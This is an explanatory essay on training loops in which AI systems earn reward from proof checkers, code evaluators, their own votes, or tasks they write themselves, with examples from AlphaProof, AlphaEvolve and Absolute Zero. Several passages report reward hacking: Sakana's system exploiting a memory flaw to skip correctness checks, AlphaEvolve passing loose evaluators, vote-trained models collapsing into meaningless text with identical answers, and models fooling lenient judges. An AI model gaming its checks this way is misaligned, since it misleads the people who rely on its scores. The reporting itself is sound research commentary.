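Lean is a widely used language for writing proofs that a program can check. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an agent that treats writing such a proof as a one-player game. The position is the set of goals still to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean called a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the goals that are left. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so short proofs score best. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the agent has to prove all of them.

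The network has 3 billion parameters and learned first from text and code, then from about 300,000 proof steps written by people. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses the network to suggest tactics and estimate how much work remains. The network then trains on the successful proofs, which improves the next search.

An agent learning to prove theorems needs a supply of statements to work on, whereas a game of chess always begins from the same position. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into roughly 80 million statements in Lean, many of them different attempts at the same problem. Some translations were wrong, but they were still valid exercises, because the agent tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean checks the result for the statement as written.

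When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof runs the loop again on that problem alone. It generates many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them until it can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems this way, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its three problems, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points.

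*Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system whose small language model starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, and no human proofs or pretraining text. The model invents conjectures (statements it will then try to prove), choosing at each step only from symbols that can lead to a well-formed statement. The same model then guides a tree search for a proof. Training favours conjectures that the system can prove, but only with difficulty.

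A conjecture counts as hard if the model assigned a low probability to the steps of the proof it eventually found. As the model improves, conjectures that were hard become easy, and it has to find harder ones. The model also learns from failed searches. If a failed search proves some other statement along the way, the program relabels those steps as a successful proof of that statement.

Over five rounds, the agents' conjectures became harder for the original model to prove. The agents also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to proof, although they had never trained on either. This is good evidence that the loop taught some mathematics that people recognise. But these theorems are elementary, and a long, tangled statement would earn the same reward if it were equally hard to prove.

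### True, and worth knowing

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important, so Schaul's imaginary prover could end up proving theorems that don't matter. When a person chooses the statement to prove, as with AlphaProof's competition problems, that person has already judged it worth proving. Judging which results matter is harder when there are hundreds of them.

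On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Mathematicians can't attribute the model's abilities to closed-loop training because OpenAI has not released it. Still, the manuscripts are the largest test so far of how people receive machine-made mathematics, some of it formally checked and much of it not.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that 127 of the 372 solved, or 34%, came with a formal check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also gives about a third. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results, citing the repository. OpenAI may have added formal proofs in the meantime,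 as it had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which could explain part of the difference, but the two counts may also use different units. By contrast, every step of all ten proofs in an August release had been verified, according to Quartz (2026).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

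A formal check establishes only that the Lean code proves the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to compare the Lean version with the paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but the checker had not examined the argument that readers of the paper were studying.

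Mathematicians disagreed more sharply about the value of the results. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". thezvi also quotes Steven Strogatz, who was amazed by a new limit on the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers. That work grows as a power of the table's width, and the manuscript lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width would multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

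Others were less impressed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on number theory and formal proof, went through thirty manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one was formally verified, Infobae reports. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one expert found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

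These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because Kontorovich and Strogatz were praising answers to questions that mathematicians had wanted to settle for decades, while the complaints concern the writing, the quantity and the more obscure problems. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer an enquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, these results may be true and new even though nobody had been looking for them.

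Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist in the group that advises OpenAI about such releases, says that the importance of a problem "is eventually measured by the new avenues it opens up". No verifier could compute that when a proof appears, because it depends on what other people do with the proof over the following years. Hairer and 27 other Fields medallists had also signed an open letter after the Navier–Stokes release, warning that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry without adding new techniques or understanding.

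Checking proofs has become much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that the company said in November that the agents could now do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the vast classification of algebraic structures called finite simple groups and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way. If this continues, mathematicians may soon have little reason to wonder whether a machine's proof is valid, though they will still have to decide which proofs are worth their time.

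### Programs that earn their score by running

For computer programs, the test can be much closer to what people want. A company that wants faster code can measure how long the code takes to run. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), applies automatic scoring to any task for which a person can write an evaluator. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs each candidate version and returns one or more scores.

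In each round, Google's Gemini language models receive a prompt containing some earlier programs and their scores, and propose edits. The evaluator runs each edited program, starting with quick tests to discard hopeless candidates. A database stores programs that score well, but keeps some variety among them so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. Later prompts draw on this database. The language models' parameters never change, so AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search and not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The stock of programs improves instead, and the evaluator's scores serve as the reward.

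AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The new method also works for complex numbers, and anyone can check it by algebra. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

Google also used the system on its own machines.

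| Task | Evaluator in the loop | Check outside the loop | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to computers in data centres | A simulator fed with records of past workloads | Measurements across Google's data centres after deployment | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Running time on real chips | Use in training Gemini | Code 23% faster on average, training time 1% shorter |
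| FlashAttention, a standard part of language models | Running time on real chips, comparison of outputs | Experts confirmed that the code was correct | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a Google chip | Automatic tests that the circuit still behaved the same | The chip's designers validated the change | Unnecessary bits removed |

Only the first of these evaluators simulated the world. It replayed old workloads and calculated how many computers would end up with spare memory but no spare processors, or the reverse, and so could take no more jobs. A rule that did well on old workloads might have failed on new ones, so Google tested it on later data before deploying it. Measurements in the data centres after deployment agreed with the simulator. This makes the 0.7% good evidence, although the figure is Google's own. The loops that timed code on a real chip were never completely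 closed, because every run took a measurement from the physical world.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) later made the loop more powerful in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* by continuing to train the language model itself with reinforcement learning while it worked on a single problem. They reported graphics-chip code that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries, improved bounds in mathematics, and a better score on a benchmark for removing noise from single-cell measurements. Users of the code want speed itself, but the biology score is only a proxy for what biologists hope to learn from cleaner data.

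In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues applied similar searches to the design of computer systems and reported running times up to five times shorter and costs up to 50% lower. They scored candidates mostly in simulators and on recorded workloads. The results are promising, but they lack measurements taken after deployment, which are what make Google's scheduling result convincing.

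An evaluator written by a person can also contain mistakes, and a strong search will find them. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Sometimes the evaluator checked that a function met a condition, such as never being negative, only at a finite set of points. AlphaEvolve could then find functions that met the condition at those points but violated it between them. The researchers had to tighten such evaluators before they could trust the scores.

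In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics chips, claiming speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that one of the featured examples ran slower than the code it replaced. The company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation program, which let some of the code skip the correctness check. The evaluation program applied an exact rule consistently, so the reward hacking came from a mismatch between the rule and what its writers had meant.

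### Wants that no rule defines

In chess, a checkmate is a win because the rules define it as one, so the rules can't be wrong about what counts as winning. Formal proof comes close to this, since mathematicians largely agree on which steps are valid. Sakana's code, by contrast, was scored by a test meant to capture something people already wanted, and the test failed to specify correctly what they meant by fast programs that gave correct answers.

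Most human wants are like the second case, and they are much harder to describe than fast code. Suppose a couple wants a good holiday. A search that scored itineraries on price, travelling time and number of sights would soon find one that does very well on all three and leaves the couple exhausted. Adding points for rest would help a little, but they may want different amounts of rest, and may find that out only on the third day. Although a program can check that the trains connect, it can't check whether the couple will be glad they went, because they have not yet taken the trip.

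Exact rules are also useful outside games and mathematics, because a program can often test part of what people want. A bridge has to carry its load and a timetable must not put a teacher in two rooms at once, whatever else people want from them. In such cases, a loop can search for designs that pass the tests, and people can choose among those. It is harder to have the loop make that choice too, because developers then need something other than a fixed rule to judge the designs.

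## Loops in which the model judges its own answers

When no fixed rule can score an answer, the easiest judge to use is the model that wrote it. A reward is intrinsic if the program computes it from the model's own outputs or internal state, with no outside check. Training on intrinsic rewards requires questions but no answer key, and several papers in 2025 reported that it worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Most of them tested it on mathematics, because researchers could withhold the correct answers during training and use them later to test what the model had learned.

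### Votes and confidence

One popular intrinsic reward is a vote. The model answers the same question $n$ times, and every attempt that agrees with the most common answer earns a point:

$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y_i)=\arg\max_{b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a(y_j)=b]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_i$ is a whole written solution and $a(y_i)$ is the final answer at the end of it.

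Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least two of three independent attempts are right is

$$0.6^3+3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4=0.648$$

so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. As the general formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) implies, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of attempts grows, provided each attempt is right more than half the time. But if the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 35.2%, and extra attempts make the vote worse.

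If each model trains until its first attempt is as accurate as the vote, and then repeats the cycle, four rounds raise the first model's accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3% and 89.9%, and lower the second's from 40% to 35.2%, 28.4%, 19.7% and 10.1%. The vote reinforces whichever answer a model already gives most often, so each model's answers become more consistent and both models earn more reward in every round.

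When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers, the most common answer will usually be correct. This probably helps in competition mathematics, where a wrong calculation can produce almost any number.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect for a standard training objective, which includes a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and training on it runs to completion, the new probability is

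$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. Repeated updates drive its probability towards 1 as long as the majority doesn't change. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

Other intrinsic rewards measure confidence directly. The entropy $H$ of the model's probabilities for the next word measures how undecided the model is. It is 1 bit if two words are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if one of the two has a probability of 90%. One confidence reward is the average entropy over the answer, with a minus sign:

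$$r(y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part already written. Another reward is the probability of the whole answer, $\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. A third, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal for every word. He et al. show that all these rewards also sharpen the model's existing preferences.

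### Where the gains turn into losses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among its 32 attempts at each question. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on problems from other competitions. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the three sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

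The third set, called DAPO, has 17,398 mostly harder problems. The model reached about 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as its reward shot up, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. By then it was writing a string of nearly random words followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agree.

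He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different intrinsic rewards, using the DAPO problems and a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Careful tuning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports that prolonged training on votes ends in collapse.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word answer has a probability of 35% and a twenty-word answer has 12%. The entropy rewards led to repetition, since a phrase the model has just written several times is easy to predict. Rewards based on votes and self-certainty degraded more slowly.

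To test the effect on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They conclude that intrinsic rewards help only where the model's confidence matches correctness.

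Models differ a good deal in how long they can train on their own votes before collapsing. In one comparison on DAPO, the votes of Llama-3.1-8B had become useless as labels by step 40 and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while those of a fine-tuned relative of the Qwen model stayed above 80% accuracy. The number of steps before collapse also predicted how much each of seven models would gain from training on true answers, so developers can use it as a low-compute test of which model to train.

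The number of problems matters too. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues think a small set protects the model because its answers to each problem soon all agree, leaving it nothing more to learn from. But He and colleagues also tried 32 problems on which almost all the majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on other competition problems, which is hard to explain if a wrong majority answer teaches the model only that answer.

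Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote does little harm by itself. Wrong votes on different problems also tend to change the parameters in unrelated directions. A hundred equal changes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one change, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. The useful part of the signal shares a direction across problems, so it dominates in a large batch.

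They tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. For one model, they then reversed some of the true labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update, but it did change when they reversed the same share by a rule targeting the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones.

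This fits the rise and fall if the model's errors are scattered at first and become alike later. A model that gives one answer to every question makes the same error everywhere, and a larger batch cannot average it out. Even before any collapse, the two kinds of training were not equivalent over a whole run, because the model trained on true answers finished ahead.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which could be as little as 1% of DAPO. This opens the loop slightly, because someone has to supply those answers, but the other two methods keep it closed. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model gave similar gains and more stable training. Training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse and brought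 accuracy close to that of training on the full set with true answers.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on rewards that were random, depended only on the answer's format, or favoured wrong answers. The models' scores on standard mathematics tests still rose considerably. A higher score after training on votes therefore does not prove that the model learned any mathematics from the votes.

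Wu and colleagues soon proposed that the models had memorised the test questions during pretraining. One can check for this by showing a model the first part of a question and seeing whether it completes the question and answers it correctly. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

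Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench, which they regard as free of leaked questions, as a control. Meaningless rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. The model had probably learned to lay out its answers better.

The researchers also looked for the memorised answers inside the network. After training on wrong rewards, the model became better at predicting the correct answers on MATH-500, a test that Qwen had probably seen, but worse at predicting the questions and answers taken together. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the recall. When the researchers restored part of these layers to their original state, accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a comparison group hardly changed. In a more selective test, they weakened the suspected memory circuit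 only where a probe detected leakage. Of the 128 MATH-500 answers that had gone from wrong to right, 19 became wrong again. These results are good causal evidence that recall produced some of the gains, but the selective test does not show that it produced most of them.

These findings weaken several earlier claims of success. TTRL, an early method of training on votes, raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Yan and colleagues found leakage in this same combination of model and test. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model, although one of their tests was the 2025 AIME, an American competition held after the model's release. Their finding that votes work nearly as well as true answers also means less than it first appeared to, because a meaningless reward might have produced part of the gain from each.

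The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar warning about confidence and entropy rewards. Memorised answers could only have hidden the collapse, so it is not in doubt. The findings also don't refute the work of Wilson and colleagues, who compared the updates themselves and included two Llama models. But to show that an intrinsic reward improves reasoning, researchers now need to use a test newer than the model and compare the results with those of a run using random rewards.

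### Asking for a verdict

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare, so it cannot score an essay. A more flexible method is to give the model written criteria and ask it to mark its own work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model write several replies to each request and mark each one. They then trained the model to prefer the replies with high marks, and the improved model wrote and marked the next batch. Its benchmark scores rose over successive rounds.

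In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) describe a version for mathematics, also known as RLSR. A frozen copy of the model reads the question and the proposed solution, then judges the solution "correct" or "incorrect". They first tried it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2.

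Researchers wrote four versions of the judge's instructions. With three of them, Qwen 2.5 7B eventually found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its true score suffered. With the fourth and most explicit version, the model improved by about 20%, much as it did with an exact checker. The reliability of the reward depended on the wording, and the researchers needed an exact checker to find out which version worked.

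The researchers also tested their method on the 20 integrals of the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43% after training on practice problems it had generated and judging its own answers, which they reported as an 8% improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger Qwen model went from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o scored only 42% on the exam. Twenty questions are too few for precise comparisons, but memorised answers are an unlikely explanation because the exam was newer than Qwen 2.5. A weaker model could plausibly judge a stronger one here, because anyone can check an integral by differentiating it.

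A model rewarded for agreeing with itself may invent tasks that make agreement easy, even when it is judging its own abilities. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had two models invent tasks and then judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. The models began to invent tasks that were too simple or too complex, or that contained words which made agreement easy. One such task was to generate an image, which is obviously impossible for a model that only writes text. The researchers had to filter these tasks out.

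With the filters in place, the models got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones on an outside test. Their scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for Qwen. Progress had nearly stopped by the 30th round.

### Stored human judgement

A learned reward model acts as a stored copy of human judgement, so there is no need to ask people again. An experiment by Bai and colleagues with two reward models suggested that optimising against such a copy stops helping after a while.

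Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

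They measured the distance $d$ from the original language model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. When the system picks the best of many answers according to the proxy, the gold score roughly follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how good the proxy is at first and $\beta$ how quickly it misleads. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight in the earlier formula.) With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold score rises to 2.5 at $d=5$ and is back at its starting level by $d=10$. For reinforcement learning they fitted a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more ratings allowed more improvement before the decline.

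Wilson and colleagues' comparison suggests why a stored judge misleads in this way. One of the rewards they tested was a learned reward model, and its updates deviated measurably from the true direction. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, it does so on every question, so its errors add up, whereas the errors of a vote would cancel. They measured single updates, not the overshoot itself, but repeated updates in the same slightly wrong direction would produce an overshoot. A larger batch wouldn't help, though fresh human ratings of the new answers might.

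### Rewards for surprise

Confidence rewards favour whatever a model finds predictable, and curiosity rewards do the opposite. The agent tries to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t=\big\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a numerical summary of the next observation and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of it. Once the agent can predict what it will observe in a place, it stops getting reward there, so it moves on to new places.

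In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone in dozens of environments, most of them video games. The agents often made good progress in the games without seeing the score. One reason is that losing usually sends a player back to the beginning, where everything is familiar. Another is that game designers put new scenes and challenges ahead of players who do well, because people enjoy them. The reward matched what people wanted largely because people had built the environments around their own curiosity.

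The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel. Each change brought up a random picture that the agent could never learn to predict, so it could keep earning reward in front of the screen, and it explored the maze much more slowly. This is known as the noisy-TV problem, and it arises because the agent earns reward for noise as well as for discoveries.

### An attempt at open-ended text

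Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, apply a related idea to emails, stories, advice and other writing that no program can check. One model, the proposer, writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$. A second model, the solver, writes an answer $a$ without seeing the hint. The program then calculates how much less likely the hint makes that answer:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

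where $T$ is the number of words or word fragments in the answer. If each has a probability of 50% without the hint and 40% with it, $\delta$ is about 0.22. The proposer's reward is $\delta$, minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests, so it looks for requests on which a hint changes the solver's answer a great deal. The solver also answers each request with the hint in view, and then trains to prefer that answer to its first one. The aim is for it to write as though it had a good hint when it has none.

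But a hint can change an answer without improving it. A hint to reply in verse would alter almost every word of a business email, and few people would want the result. The designers limit this risk by training the solver only on the pairs in the lower half of the $\delta$ scores, since a very high score can mean that the hint gave the answer away or pulled the solver too far from its usual writing. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the hinted answers that pass this filter are usually better, but nothing in the loop checks this assumption.

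The researchers tested general replies with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, judged the comparisons, and the win rates are adjusted for reply length. After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while that of Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. On a separate test of instructions that a program can check, both models improved by about one percentage point on the strictest measure.

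The case for G-Zero is partly that language models have weaknesses as judges, including biases toward certain formats and wordy answers. The final evaluation uses such a judge, Qwen3-235B, but this is safer than using one for training because the solver never learned from Qwen3-235B's judgments. Even so, a judge with those biases may fav ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​our replies that readers would not, and the evaluation showed an improvement in only one of the two models.

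## Loops in which the model writes its own tasks

G-Zero's proposer writes requests that no program can check, so nothing in its loop distinguishes a better answer from a merely different one. A proposer that writes programs has an advantage because a computer can run each program and record what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Absolute Zero*, where one language model writes small programming puzzles, solves them and trains on the results, with nobody supplying questions or answers along the way.

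### Absolute Zero step by step

A round starts with the model as proposer. It receives a few puzzles from earlier rounds, is told to come up with something different, and writes a short Python program and an input. The Python interpreter then runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't have to know the answer. For example, if the program reverses a list and then drops every second item, and the input is the list 4, 7, 1, 9, the interpreter returns 9, 7.

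The program must run without an error, avoid certain packages that could damage the computer, and give the same output when run twice on the same input. If it passes, the model acts as the solver. Sometimes it gets the program and the input and has to work out the output. Sometimes it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces this output, and any such input counts as correct. It may also have to write a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter then runs the solver's program on further examples, so a program that only stores the answers it was shown would fail.

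The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and loses half a point for a wrong one or a whole point for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds in 6 of 8, the proposer receives 0.25. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once in eight attempts, and it drops to zero when the solver never succeeds. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for puzzles that the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours puzzles of moderate difficulty.

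Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4. This score is the mean of two averages, one over three coding tests and the other over six mathematics tests. The best earlier model of the same size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

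Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model went from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. It could have learned from the puzzles to reason more carefully in general. But meaningless rewards have also raised the mathematics scores of a closely related Qwen model, and the main comparison includes no run with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, which is less prone to this effect, gained 3.2 points from the same loop, compared with 4.5 from training on curated mathematics problems. So models probably do learn something from the loop, but meaningless rewards might have produced part of Qwen's gain too.

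"Zero data" means that the loop needs no collection of questions and answers. It still starts from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text and code, and engineers supply the interpreter, the kinds of puzzle and the instructions. They wrote only one puzzle themselves, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the loop could have started without it. Pretraining mattered much more than this puzzle. Before training in the loop, the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points higher in mathematics than the coding version, and afterwards it scored 0.7 points lower.

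The reward also depends only on the puzzles. The Llama model occasionally wrote chains of reasoning that the researchers found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". Nothing in the loop discouraged this, because the interpreter checks only answers.

*Tool-R0* (2026) applies the same division of labour to agents that use software tools. A generator writes a user's question, a list of tools and the correct call to one of them. It earns reward for using the right format and for writing valid tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then practises on these tasks in order of difficulty. *Tool-R0* reports that its agents outperform those trained on supervised data. But the generator writes the answers as well as the questions, so if it uses a tool incorrectly and the validity checks miss the mistake, the solver will learn the same mistake.

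### What keeps the loop from collapsing

The interpreter does several jobs in Absolute Zero. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs to see which ones the loop needs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles it had written itself, in which it had to predict the output of a Python program. In some runs, a filter admitted a puzzle to training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. In others, they accepted any puzzle in a readable format.

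The researchers varied the proposer's and solver's rewards separately. In one version, the solver earned its reward by matching the interpreter's output. In the other, a softened form of the majority vote, its reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and failure was judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers tested seven of the eight combinations, then repeated these tests in an invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns a single whole number.

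| Filter | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
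| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the filter on, a solver trained without the right answers did almost as well as one whose answers were all checked against the interpreter. This is likely because wrong answers scatter when a puzzle has one definite answer, as in competition mathematics. Some of the rise from 0.14 is probably just a raw model learning how to format its answers. The loop also doesn't rely on self-judgement alone, because the filter has to run every program.

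With the filter off, all the Python runs ended far below where they started. The solvers rewarded for agreement converged within about 200 steps on answers that were unanimous and almost always wrong. The solvers graded by the interpreter failed because their training pool filled with programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. The interpreter reports one of the possible outputs, and the solver cannot predict which.

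Such programs cannot exist in the invented language, where the solvers graded by the interpreter stayed close to their starting accuracy without a filter. Pu and colleagues claim that no reward they tested is sufficient once the filter is gone. Their results support this for Python, but the more general lesson is that questions need definite answers, which either a filter or a well-chosen language can guarantee.

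They also tested a leaky filter, which let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. In this experiment, neither reward used the interpreter. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.674 with no leakage to 0.651 at 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. A warning sign appeared in the training data at only 5% leakage, when the gap between how often the solver's answers agreed with each other and how often they were right rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

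At 40% leakage, the model had already lost the skill it was practising, but its broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only that average would have missed the loss.

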